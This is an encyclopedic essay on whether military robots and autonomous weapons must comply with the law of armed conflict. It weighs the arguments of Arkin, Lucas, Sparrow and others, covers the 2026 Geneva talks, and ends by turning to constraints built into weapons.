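# Must military robots be built to obey the law of war, and who should require it?

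## The requirement and the rules of war it refers to

A military robot is a machine used by armed forces that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts physically, whether or not a person steers it from a distance. Many carry no weapon, and soldiers use them to inspect roadside bombs or look into caves. Others can use force, and since the mid-2000s philosophers, roboticists and officers have argued over what such a robot must be able to do before it is used in war. One answer, the compliance requirement, is that it must be able to obey the law of armed conflict in the role its users give it, or else not be used in that role. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, is the body of treaties and customary rules on how armies may fight.

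For now, the compliance requirement refers to rules that predate autonomous weapons and that states wrote with human fighters in mind. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), without agreeing on a protocol for them. A group of governmental experts adopted a set of elements for a future instrument by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair recounts in a transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the conference gave the group two more years and, Anews reports, left open whether the result will be binding.

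### From remote control to autonomy

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) did most to set the terms of the early debate with *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study they wrote at California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research. They defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, "thinks" and acts. They excluded anything that depends wholly on its operator, such as a toy car on a tether, but included the Predator drone because it handles some of its own navigation. This definition is awkward to apply to some real weapons. According to Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, SWORDS, a tracked vehicle with a gun mount that American troops used in Iraq, had very little intelligence of its own; a soldier drove and fired it by radio or cable. The broader definition above includes SWORDS, which seems right for this purpose because the law covers the shot however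 intelligent the machine is.

Lin and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, once someone has switched the machine on, and "at least in some areas of operation". A machine can therefore be autonomous in one task and not in another, as when a drone flies itself home but a person decides every shot. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly this definition in its directive on such weapons, and includes systems that a supervisor can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it covers radar-homing missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, some of them purely mechanical and decades old. Britain's defence ministry once used a stricter definition,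 which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A compliance requirement that used this stricter definition would cover almost nothing that armies own.

Military robots vary in how much they do without a person. A remotely piloted drone is at one end of the range. Its crew watch a video feed, choose a target and fire, so it is a military robot but not an autonomous weapon system. A warship's anti-missile gun is near the other end. Once the crew switch it on, its software picks out incoming objects by features such as speed and course and opens fire, because a person would take too long. A sailor may stand by to stop it.

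A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until there is a target to hit, then dives. In some cases an operator picks the target on a screen. In others, software compares what the sensor detects with a stored target type, such as the emissions of an air-defence radar, and the aircraft dives without anyone's approval. The munition is an autonomous weapon system only in this second mode, and a single model may offer both.

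A drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link is the hardest kind to classify as autonomous or not. An operator marks a vehicle, jamming cuts the signal, and the drone's software keeps tracking the vehicle and flies the drone into it. Shortly before the Geneva experts adopted their report, their chair explained how he understood the agreed wording, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the attacking personnel have determined from a class of targets within which the system determines what to strike. By that test, a drone that stays on the marked vehicle is striking a target that a human selected. If it loses that vehicle behind trees and locks on to another of the same type, the software has selected the target. The chair added that the wording concerns what a system is capable of, whatever its purpose or primary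 function, so a drone that can switch targets in this way may count as autonomous even in an attack where it does not.

### The rules, and a case for each

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over this law, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). An enemy could lawfully strike the bus while it carried troops, but afterwards it is a civilian object again, even though it looks exactly the same. Attackers are much less likely to misjudge the status of tanks, warships and military radars, which are military objectives "by nature".

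Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose an officer finds an ammunition lorry, which is a lawful target, parked against a block of flats. If thirty people are asleep in the flats and the lorry is one of several hundred, the officer can hardly justify destroying it. If its shells are an hour away from guns that are about to break the officer's own line, destroying it may be justified because the military advantage is greater. The law sets no fixed ratio between harm and advantage, and the advantage depends on the plan of battle, which the weapon's sensors cannot detect.

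Precautions are the duty to do what is feasible to verify targets, to limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. If a family car pulls up at a command post while a missile is on its way there, the crew must steer the missile into an empty field if they still can. Sari (2026), writing on how autonomous weapons select targets, splits verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal character, and individuating the target, which means establishing which particular person or object it is. He argues that the duty attaches to the actual person or object that comes under attack. On that view, the duty is hard to meet with a munition that finds its target an hour after launch, because the crew may have carefully checked a category of target without checking the particular truck the munition attacks.

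The law of war forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because of surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Singer describes a group of Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War who saw a Pioneer drone overhead. They knew that shelling usually followed, because the Pioneer spotted targets for the sixteen-inch guns of American battleships. They waved bed sheets and undershirts at it, which Singer says was the first time human soldiers surrendered to an unmanned system. The drone only sent pictures, and the people who received them recognized the surrender. A machine that chose its own targets would have needed some way to recognize the gesture itself, or a person to see it in time.

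Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. A tank crew may lawfully fire on an enemy tank as soon as they see it. But if a ceasefire is due at midnight, their commander might order them not to fire unless the other side fires first. A crew that fires first has disobeyed an order, perhaps gravely, but has not broken the law of armed conflict.

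Legal rules differ from moral ones. A legal rule comes from a treaty or the settled practice of states and binds those it covers whether or not they approve of it, while a moral rule rests on reasons and doesn't depend on anyone having signed it. For example, an enemy soldier bathing in a river with his rifle on the bank is a lawful target, but some soldiers with such a man in their sights have held their fire, though the law didn't require them to. The law does draw on morality in one place. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, repeats an old formula under which people whom no treaty covers are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A lawyer who has to apply that formula cannot ignore morality entirely. For most purposes, though, building a robot that obeys the law is a different goal from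 building one that acts well, and the people who first stated the compliance requirement deliberately chose the former.

### How the early proponents put it

Lin and colleagues wanted a robot that "performs better than humans do on the battlefield", above all by committing fewer unlawful acts. They set aside whether anyone could build a perfectly ethical one. They suggested that engineers need only program the robot to comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or to act ethically in the specific situations where it will serve. They called this both a low standard and a profoundly important hurdle. They also noted that such programming "may not be as straightforward" as it first appears, and much of the later dispute is about how difficult it is.

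In *Robots in War*, a shorter version of the study, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) give their clearest reasons for thinking the human standard low. They cite a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserve respect and dignity, well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade, and about one in ten reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily. These results show that the conduct of human soldiers leaves room for improvement. But the survey recorded only attitudes and admissions, so it does not give a rate of war crimes, and it does not show how a robot would behave in the same conditions.

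Lin and colleagues were just as worried about machines. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned and killed nine friendly soldiers. A few months later the press reported that the US Army had grounded several SWORDS robots in Iraq after they aimed their guns at friendly troops, though later reports denied this and mentioned only malfunctions during development. Congress had also ordered that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues feared a rush to market, and found that the word "ethics" did not appear in the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032.

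Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran the engineering programme behind the Navy study. His technical report *Governing Lethal Behavior* proposed a robot architecture that would keep lethal behaviour within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The abstract, partly reproduced on FoAM's *robot ethics* page, lists four components: one to suppress unethical actions after the robot has generated them (later called the "ethical governor"), one to build the constraints into behaviour from the start, one that uses something like emotion to adapt the robot after a wrongful act, and one to advise operators of their responsibility for deploying it. In the closing section, quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin describes these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

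George Lucas, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School and the US Naval Academy, proposed making compliance with the law of war a requirement for military robots. He had grown impatient with moral argument about robots, which he thought led engineers to see ethicists as Luddites. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) asks why we should not simply require engineers and the military to design, build and operate to clear standards if they can, and "otherwise to desist until they succeed". He writes that "we neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical", but that they must be safe and reliable, and their programming must conform to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Lucas meant this requirement as an alternative to a ban, which he thought premature and impossible to enforce against the states most likely to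 ignore it.

### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets the case out as a formal argument. Put together from what they wrote, it goes like this:

1. Whoever uses a weapon must be able to use it lawfully.
2. When a robot selects the target, lawful use depends on its design and on the limits that people set for it beforehand.
3. So nobody may give a robot a role in which it cannot comply.
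4. Officials and engineers control design and fielding.
5. So officials and engineers must require compliance.

Hardly anyone disputes that weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war are prohibited. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains much of this law, prohibits means of combat that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The experts' 2025 draft would likewise prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon system that is incapable of lawful use. States do disagree on lesser points. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, told the Geneva meeting in September 2026 that it read every "must" in the text as a reminder of each state's existing obligations, and did not accept that the text reflects settled customary law.

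The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A soldier with a rifle can judge the target at the moment of firing. With an autonomous weapon system, somebody has to make that judgment earlier, partly in a laboratory and partly in a command post. Sari describes a process in which operational and legal criteria progressively narrow the possible targets, so even a genuinely autonomous system never does all of the selecting. According to the 2025 draft, a commander can still limit the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks the system may make on its own. Premise 2 therefore concerns these limits as well as the software. An unsophisticated weapon used within tight limits may be lawful where a sophisticated one used without limits is not.

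Step 3 follows if "cannot comply" means that no available mix of design and limits would make the use lawful. But the argument does not specify how often a robot may go wrong before we say that it cannot comply. Some level of error is plainly too high, but the law does not treat every tragic mistake by a soldier as a breach, so demanding zero errors would hold the robot to a stricter standard than anyone else. The argument is right to speak of roles, because a gun that fires on any fast object closing with the ship may be acceptable far out at sea but unacceptable beside an airport.

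Premise 4 is true, with exceptions. Lin and colleagues warn that teams write programs with millions of lines of code that no single member fully knows, that parts of these programs interact in untested ways, and that a robot that learns from experience will by design do things its makers did not foresee. The ICRC adds that other forces, including armed groups, may acquire anti-personnel weapons of this kind and modify or misuse them. Officials decide what their own forces field, but they don't control everything that happens to the technology.

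Reaching step 5 requires a premise missing from the list, because controlling something does not by itself create a duty. One such premise is that people must prevent serious wrongs when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice and their work would otherwise contribute to those wrongs. Few people would reject this principle, but they disagree about how much sacrifice is reasonable when an enemy is fielding the same weapons without the same scruples, and about how to divide the duty among a minister, a commander and a programmer who each control a different part.

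### Three readings of the requirement

The plainest reading of the requirement, and the one in Lucas's question, is "comply or do not field." It sets a minimum standard, which an army can meet by never buying an autonomous weapon system. It is also less favorable to robots than Lucas's tone suggests, because how many it excludes depends on how well they can comply in practice. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, against civilians and also against wounded or surrendering fighters. Partly for that reason, it asks states to ban such weapons and to restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. Lucas and the ICRC can agree on premise 1 and still reach very different conclusions, because they expect different things of the machines.

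On a more ambitious reading, robots must be built to comply *better* than soldiers do. This was the goal of the Navy study, and Lucas partly supports it. His "Arkin test" permits a robot that keeps to the law at least as reliably as human beings in similar circumstances. He adds that using the robot becomes morally required when it is expected both to reduce the risk to one's own side and to comply better. To make the comparison possible, he wants testers to set numerical benchmarks of human performance in advance. But a robot can do better than soldiers on average and still fail badly in one kind of situation. A sentry robot might wrongly shoot half as many people as human sentries do, but shoot everyone who tries to surrender to it. No commander could lawfully post it where the enemy is likely to surrender, and "comply or do not field" would rule out that role whatever its average.

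The remaining reading places the duty on the whole system of machine, operator and limits of use. It fits the law best, because the law of armed conflict puts its obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", as the 2025 draft says. The same draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use and effects of these weapons. Lucas's precept similarly forbids anyone to delegate the decision to attack solely to an unmanned system without human oversight. On this reading, the ship's gun need not tell an airliner from a missile, provided that the crew can and that they switch it on only when no airliner is near. The machine's defenders also cannot rely on software alone, because even a robot with excellent software fails the requirement if a commander sends it into a crowded market with no limit on time or area.

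This is the most defensible of the three, and the hardest to check. Testers can measure a robot's error rate on a range, but they can't so easily measure how it performs with a tired operator and a commander in a hurry. It also lets the designer rely on the commander's limits while the commander relies on the design. Those limits can matter a great deal when the drone loses its radio link. If the operator has verified the vehicle and the drone needs four more seconds to reach it, the human check still covers the strike. But if the software is allowed to keep searching for twenty minutes, the vehicle may have stopped outside a clinic by the time the drone arrives, and nobody will be able to call off the attack.

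## Whether obeying the law of war is the right thing to ask of a robot

The compliance requirement holds robots to the law of armed conflict. Some philosophers think this standard is too low, because a robot could follow every rule and still wrong the people it kills. Arkin, the roboticist behind the ethical governor, answers that soldiers often break the existing rules, so a machine that followed them would save lives.

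### Why Arkin expects robots to do better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects robots to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. One reason is that a robot need not protect itself. When a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, it may carry a bomb or a frightened family, and a soldier who waits to find out may die. A robot can wait because, if it waits too long, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

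A robot would also feel no fear or rage, and it could combine reports from many sensors faster than a person. Arkin hopes it would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He says this tendency probably contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and that its presence alone might make them behave better.

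The argument about self-protection is the strongest of these, but it doesn't favour autonomy over remote control. A drone's crew on another continent are in no danger either, and they can wait just as long. Arkin does see a drawback in that distance, since people who kill from thousands of miles away may stop feeling that they are killing anyone. His case for removing the operator therefore depends mostly on emotion, speed and attention. The robot might not wait anyway, because if each one costs as much as a fighter jet, a commander may well set it to shoot early.

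Replacing soldiers with robots would also leave some causes of war crimes in place. Arkin lists explanations that other writers have given for these crimes. They include a desire for revenge after heavy losses, immaturity and poor training, but also unclear orders, a poorly defined enemy and pressure from above for a high body count. The last three could spoil a robot's mission as easily as a soldier's. Civilians also die because somebody wants them dead, as a punishment or to drive out an ethnic group. Arkin says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. Even if it is, a commander who thinks this way might find a weapon without feelings very useful. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin therefore wants robots to have the right to refuse unethical orders. He also lists, as one objection to his programme, the danger that reckless or immoral people will control the overrides.

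### What the survey of troops in Iraq can show

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from the Army survey that Lin and colleagues also cited. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that an Army team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team was there to study mental health but asked about ethics for the first time because commanders there wanted to improve training.

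In the results that Arkin reproduces, 38% of marines and 47% of soldiers agreed that non-combatants deserve respect, and 17% of the troops thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. About one in ten troops admitted mistreatment, meaning that they had unnecessarily hit or kicked someone or damaged property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to admit this.

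These figures do not describe the average soldier, because officials had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat, according to HuffPost. Published accounts of the survey also disagree. Arkin's figure implies that up to 55% of soldiers would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person, while Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give 44% for the same survey. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had hostile thoughts had not acted on them or mistreated anyone. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Findings of Mental Health Assessment*, reports this remark alongside the 10% who said they had mistreated someone.

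The survey supports Arkin on one point, since misconduct was associated with anger and heavy combat, and a machine has no anger. But it provides very little evidence about unlawful attacks, because the acts it counted were mostly assaults and vandalism. A loitering munition cannot kick a prisoner or vandalize a house. Its likely mistakes, such as taking a tractor for a rocket launcher, are unlike anything the survey found.

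Soldiers' conduct may also improve with training, so the 2006 survey doesn't show how they will always behave. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade of about 3,500 in Iraq whose officers had led discussions of battlefield ethics, lasting 60 to 90 minutes and built around clips from films such as *Platoon*. The share of soldiers who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% in a sample of 397 questioned beforehand to 5.0% in a sample of 421 questioned about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Reports of hitting or kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, though a drop of that size could be chance.

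The study had no control group, and soldiers who have just taken an ethics course may be less willing to admit misconduct. On the other hand, Warner and colleagues had reason to expect conduct to get worse as a deployment went on. If even half of the improvement was real, a robot that behaved better than the soldiers of 2006 might still behave worse than soldiers with an afternoon's training.

### The average soldier is the wrong benchmark

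Suppose an army can clear mortar teams out of a town in three ways. Going by past operations, its infantry will wrongly kill three civilians for every ten fighters, through malice or carelessness. An autonomous munition will kill two, and a drone with a trained crew will kill one. The munition meets a standard set by the average soldier but not one set by the best available alternative, which is the crewed drone unless jamming has grounded it.

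The ratio alone doesn't determine whether the attacks were lawful. If the two civilians died because they were near a mortar, and the harm was not excessive, the attacks may have been lawful. But if they died because the software mistakes men carrying pipes for mortar crews, and the commander knew this and launched it anyway, she did not do what was feasible to verify her targets. She can't excuse herself by saying the infantry would have done worse.

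The numbers for the infantry and the munition come from Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect*. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, supports a ban on autonomous weapons but thinks the case for them is better than most critics admit. He argues that someone who kills two civilians deliberately or negligently cannot justify it by pointing out that others typically kill three. Soldiers can choose not to do such things, so he considers it reasonable to expect perfection of them, even though they seldom achieve it. He thinks sending robots that will foreseeably violate distinction and proportionality is defensible only if nothing matters except the number of dead civilians.

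This demand for perfect conduct is too strict as it stands, because it makes sense for someone who can choose, and a robot doesn't choose in that sense. The commander does owe perfection in her own choices, so she must never order an unlawful attack or be careless about doing so. She doesn't have to guarantee that every weapon she uses will work every time, which would be impossible even with artillery. But Sparrow is right that a good average doesn't excuse a kind of error that the user knows about and could avoid.

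Some supporters appeal instead to the preferences of the people at risk. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to Pakistani army operations because the army was much more destructive. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two dangers have not freely consented to either. That seems right, but their preference is still some evidence of which method did less harm. Those drones had human crews, however, so the preference is not evidence about drones without them.

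The most sensible order is to apply the law first and then compare the robot with the best alternative. The law already partly requires this comparison, because the duty of precautions obliges an attacker to do what is feasible to choose weapons that keep civilian harm low. The average soldier is a relevant comparison only when the army would otherwise send average soldiers.

### Whether robot killing is disrespectful

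Even if a robot passed all of these tests, many people would be uneasy about letting it kill, and Sparrow asks whether they have a good reason. He starts from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who based the rules of war on respect for persons. Nagel held that an attacker must still treat the person attacked as a subject and not merely as part of the situation. For example, an attacker who applies the rule of distinction by asking whether somebody is a civilian acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. But when an autonomous weapon system selects the target, nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die. If respect requires such a decision, the attack is disrespectful even when the target is lawful.

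Sparrow also supplies the most effective reply. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates is unlikely to know who is there. When a soldier buries a mine, it is not yet determined whom it will kill. If respect is possible with these weapons, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with a robot. On this view, the robot is a tool, and the relationship that matters is between the officer who launched it and the people it kills.

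This reply has two weaknesses. Many people dislike mines and long-range missiles for much the same reasons, so the comparison may lower their opinion of those weapons without improving their opinion of robots. Also, an officer who fires a cruise missile has at least chosen a place and a time, but as Sparrow points out, the more advocates praise a robot's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out an officer's intention.

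Sparrow ends up relying on convention. People regard mutilating a dead enemy as a war crime, even though it causes him no suffering, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what people generally think it is. Sparrow thinks people already have a similar shared understanding about robots, and he cites an opinion survey that found high hostility to giving them a licence to kill. On this argument, a robot attack expresses disrespect because most people see it that way, and states may treat such weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He rejects the reply that a Hellfire missile does the same thing to its victim whoever fires it. He says the officer launches an autonomous aircraft, not Hellfires, so we have to judge the aircraft as the means of killing.

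Sparrow admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics might prefer. It is weaker still if people are hostile to robots because they expect them to shoot the wrong targets, since better robots would remove that objection. The comparison with corpses is also flawed, because an army gains almost nothing by mutilating the dead and so gives up little by following the convention against it. Giving up a weapon that spares civilians could lead to more deaths, and a shared feeling about what is respectful would have to be very important to outweigh them.

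### Dignity and the right reasons

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, objects to how autonomous weapons would decide to kill. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) he starts from the premise that nobody may take a life arbitrarily. He argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in the circumstances, and that software that sorts people into targets and non-targets doesn't consider anything in this sense. Making the software more accurate would not change this, just as a machine that convicted only guilty people would still not be a court, because nobody would have heard the case.

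But soldiers in war have never been given a hearing before they are killed. An artillery crew shelling a trench doesn't consider the men in it one by one, and the law allows this because they are enemy fighters. In *Robo-Wars*, Leveringhaus and Giacca distinguish the law of armed conflict from human rights law. The law of armed conflict does not prohibit killing legitimate targets, provided the attacker respects its other rules. Human rights law, which mainly governs state force in peacetime, allows officials to kill only as a last resort to protect life. Asaro's argument is much more convincing about policing, where an officer has to judge whether a particular person must be shot now.

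The same distinction limits the compliance requirement. A sentry gun on a peacetime border could comply fully with the law of armed conflict and still kill people unlawfully, because that law does not apply there.

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, called for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots in 2013, when he was the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He argued that people have a right to be treated as human beings even when others may lawfully kill them. On this argument, a machine that kills on the basis of sensor readings treats its victim as an object and leaves the victim nobody to appeal to. But people killed in a bombardment can't appeal to anyone either, and it is not obvious that they die with more dignity. The argument also has to account for the people a more accurate weapon would have saved, such as a woman shot by frightened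 infantry because her government gave up that weapon to protect other people's dignity.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser focus on the killer instead of the victim. They argue that decisions to kill should be made for the right reasons. Their example is a racist who joins the army to kill people of a certain ethnicity but kills only lawful targets. He breaks no rule of war, but there seems to be something wrong with what he does, and with knowingly sending him to do it. They also argue that a machine can't act for moral reasons at all, so its killings are morally deficient in at least one respect, even if a good soldier would have killed the same people.

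A torpedo doesn't act for reasons either, and nobody objects to that, because the crew who fired it had reasons. Defenders of robots can say the same about the officer who launches one, though she had reasons for an operation and may have had none for each death. Some of the unease about the racist also comes from a simpler worry that he might start killing civilians as soon as nobody was watching. Still, Purves and colleagues reach a conclusion modest enough to withstand most of these objections: the robot is deficient in one respect, which is a reason against using it, but saving enough civilians could outweigh that reason.

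### Lawful killing in an unjust war

Jeff McMahan, an American moral philosopher, argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that the law permits many killings that morality forbids. He holds that a person loses the right not to be killed only through his own actions, such as posing an unjust threat to others. A soldier who defends his country against an invader has done nothing to lose that right, so the invader's troops wrong him when they kill him, even though the law of armed conflict allows fighters on both sides to attack each other. On this view, a robot in the invader's army could obey the law perfectly and still wrong every defender it killed.

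McMahan doesn't conclude that the law should give the right to fight only to the just side. Nearly every army believes its side is just, so both sides would claim the right, and each would feel free to punish the other's soldiers as murderers. Equal rules at least give both sides a reason to spare prisoners. Building robots to assess the justice of the war would be equally pointless, since engineers on each side would program them to conclude that their own side is just.

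But robots would remove one obstacle to unjust wars. Soldiers sometimes desert or refuse to fight, and governments have to take this into account. Arkin's robot would refuse an order that broke the rules in its software, but it would carry out an aggressor's lawful orders. Sparrow adds that governments may go to war more readily when machines take the risks, though he says this also applies to remotely piloted aircraft.

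### Mercy

The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack certain people but very rarely requires them to. A soldier bathing in a river, for example, is a lawful target, but an enemy might decide to spare him. A robot that attacked every lawful target would kill him, along with an army cook asleep in his tent. It would kill more people than soldiers who sometimes spare lawful targets, without breaking the law.

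It is hard to say how many more people robots would kill than human soldiers do. Arkin lists a reluctance to shoot among human failings. He cites an American study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned how S. L. A. Marshall, who ran the study, arrived at his figure, and fear or confusion may explain much of the men's failure to fire. But if even a small part of it was unwillingness to kill, robots that always fired when the law allowed would make battles much deadlier.

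Armies don't have to use robots in that way. A commander can write rules of engagement that forbid the robot to fire on anyone asleep or running away. These rules can be more generous to the enemy than rules for soldiers, because the robot's survival hardly matters. Such a rule would spare the man in the river, even if some people might call it a policy rather than mercy.

The difficulty is with cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a ten-year-old girl is carrying shells to a gun crew during a battle. The law may well treat her as taking a direct part in the fighting, which would make her a lawful target. Many soldiers would still refuse to shoot her, but a robot would shoot unless someone had thought to write a rule about children. Arkin has proposed a component that works something like guilt, but it would not help here, because it responds to wrongful acts and shooting her would be lawful under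 the robot's rules.

The discretion that lets soldiers spare a lawful target out of pity also lets them kill a prisoner out of hatred, and Arkin's robots would do neither. Whether losing both would be an improvement depends on which happens more often, and the Iraq survey didn't cover acts of mercy.

### The Martens clause

The Geneva experts' 2025 draft repeats the Martens clause, a formula about humanity and public conscience. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, introduced it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. States could not agree on everything there, so the clause said that people were still protected in cases the treaty did not cover. Opponents of autonomous weapons cite it because it might turn a widespread moral objection into a legal one.

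Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause can do. On a cautious reading, it means only that custom still binds states where no treaty rule applies. On a middle reading, it also helps to interpret existing rules whose meaning is in doubt. On a bolder reading, a weapon is unlawful if it offends humanity or the public conscience, and Sparrow's opinion survey would then be evidence in a legal argument. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the clause had proved an effective response to rapid changes in military technology, but it did not conclude that every use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful. If the clause couldn't settle that question, it probably can't ban robots on its own.

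Public conscience is also hard to measure. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states supported a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, as the Red Cross noted in a statement quoted by A News. The vote shows that most governments want rules, but not that they think it inhumane for a robot to kill an enemy soldier. A government could also support negotiations out of concern for civilians, or because its rivals are ahead in the technology.

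So the clause alone can't justify a ban, but it does matter to the requirement that robots obey the law. It stops a manufacturer from arguing that anything the treaties don't mention is allowed. It also means that a robot's coded rules can't contain all of the law, because no engineer knows how to code the dictates of public conscience.

### The promise of lawful robots, and the Red Cross alternative

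Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, fears that the promise of lawful robots will help justify unlawful ones. Research like Arkin's suggests that machines will one day obey the law, and officials can cite it when critics ask about the weapons they are buying now, which can't obey it. By the time anyone finds out whether the research has succeeded, those weapons will be in service and other countries will have copied them.

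Arkin's own list of objections in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* includes the danger that the military will co-opt research on ethical robots to justify other political agendas. Arkin also says that robots must adhere to the same laws as humans or stay off the battlefield. If governments followed that rule, Sharkey's worry would largely disappear. But the rule works only if someone checks the robots before they are deployed, and Arkin begins *The Case for Ethical Autonomy* by saying that armies will eventually deploy autonomous robots whatever happens. A reader who accepts this can easily treat compliance as something to improve later. Sparrow instead concludes that if military competition between states is driving the technology, a treaty may be the only way to stop it.

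In November 2026 the Red Cross renewed its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to A News. This goes further than requiring robots to obey the law of war. However much software improves, the ban would still rule out a robot that attacked only enemy fighters in a valley with no civilians and never made a mistake. The Red Cross has ethical reasons for the ban, and it also doubts whether such weapons could obey the law.

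The Red Cross would prohibit a robot that shoots a rifleman but only restrict an autonomous missile that hits a tank. One might object that the ethical reasons for the prohibition also apply to the missile, which kills the three or four people inside the tank. If it is degrading to die by a machine's decision, the tank crew seem to have the same complaint as the rifleman.

The practical case for its line is better. Software can look for a tank without classifying people, whereas a robot that hunts people has to tell a fighter from a farmer, and a wounded fighter from one lying in ambush. Tank crews can also climb out and walk away from the target, which a rifleman can't do because he is the target. The line is still imperfect. Sparrow gives the example of a warship holed below the waterline, whose whole crew are busy keeping it afloat. It is no longer a threat, but on radar it may look just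 like a ship that is still fighting.

A ban is also easier to check than a promise of good performance, because inspectors can examine what a weapon is designed to attack without estimating how well it would perform. But a ban would forbid even a lawful anti-personnel robot, if anyone ever built one. That drawback is small as long as no one has shown that such a robot is possible outside very restricted settings. If someone did show it, and the robot clearly saved civilians, the Red Cross would have to rely on its ethical reasons alone, which are the weaker half of its case.

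### Necessary but not sufficient

Compliance is necessary, and not only because the law requires it. A low average rate of violations doesn't excuse errors that the commander can foresee, as with the sentry robot that shoots everyone who tries to surrender. The hardest case for this view is a robot that breaks the law less often than the only soldiers available, because sending the soldiers instead seems perverse. But the commander can use the robot somewhere else or fix the fault, and if she can do neither, she must look for another way to fight.

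Obeying the law of war is not enough. A robot that obeys it can still serve an aggressor, or kill a child whom any decent soldier would spare. These would be serious faults in a human army too, and correcting them is mostly up to the governments that start wars and the commanders who write the rules of engagement. The objections from respect, dignity and right reasons, by contrast, count against the robot even where a soldier could rightly have fired the same shot. They aren't strong enough to justify forbidding a weapon that would spare many civilians, but they are a good reason to keep a human crew where a robot would be only slightly better or merely cheaper.

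Demanding an ethical robot instead of a lawful one would not help, because engineers would have no agreed specification to build to. As Sparrow says, philosophers still disagree about whether moral intuitions ultimately rest on duties, consequences or virtues. The law of armed conflict is incomplete and sometimes too permissive, but states have written most of it down.

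## How legal constraints can be built into a weapon

States wrote the law of armed conflict for people, so an engineer who wants to put it into a weapon has to turn its rules into conditions that a machine can check. A limit in a weapon's software or hardware that stops it from carrying out certain attacks is called a built-in constraint. As early as 1907, a Hague convention forbade torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss, and allowed drifting contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the people who laid them. Manufacturers could meet both rules with a built-in mechanism that sank or disarmed the weapon.

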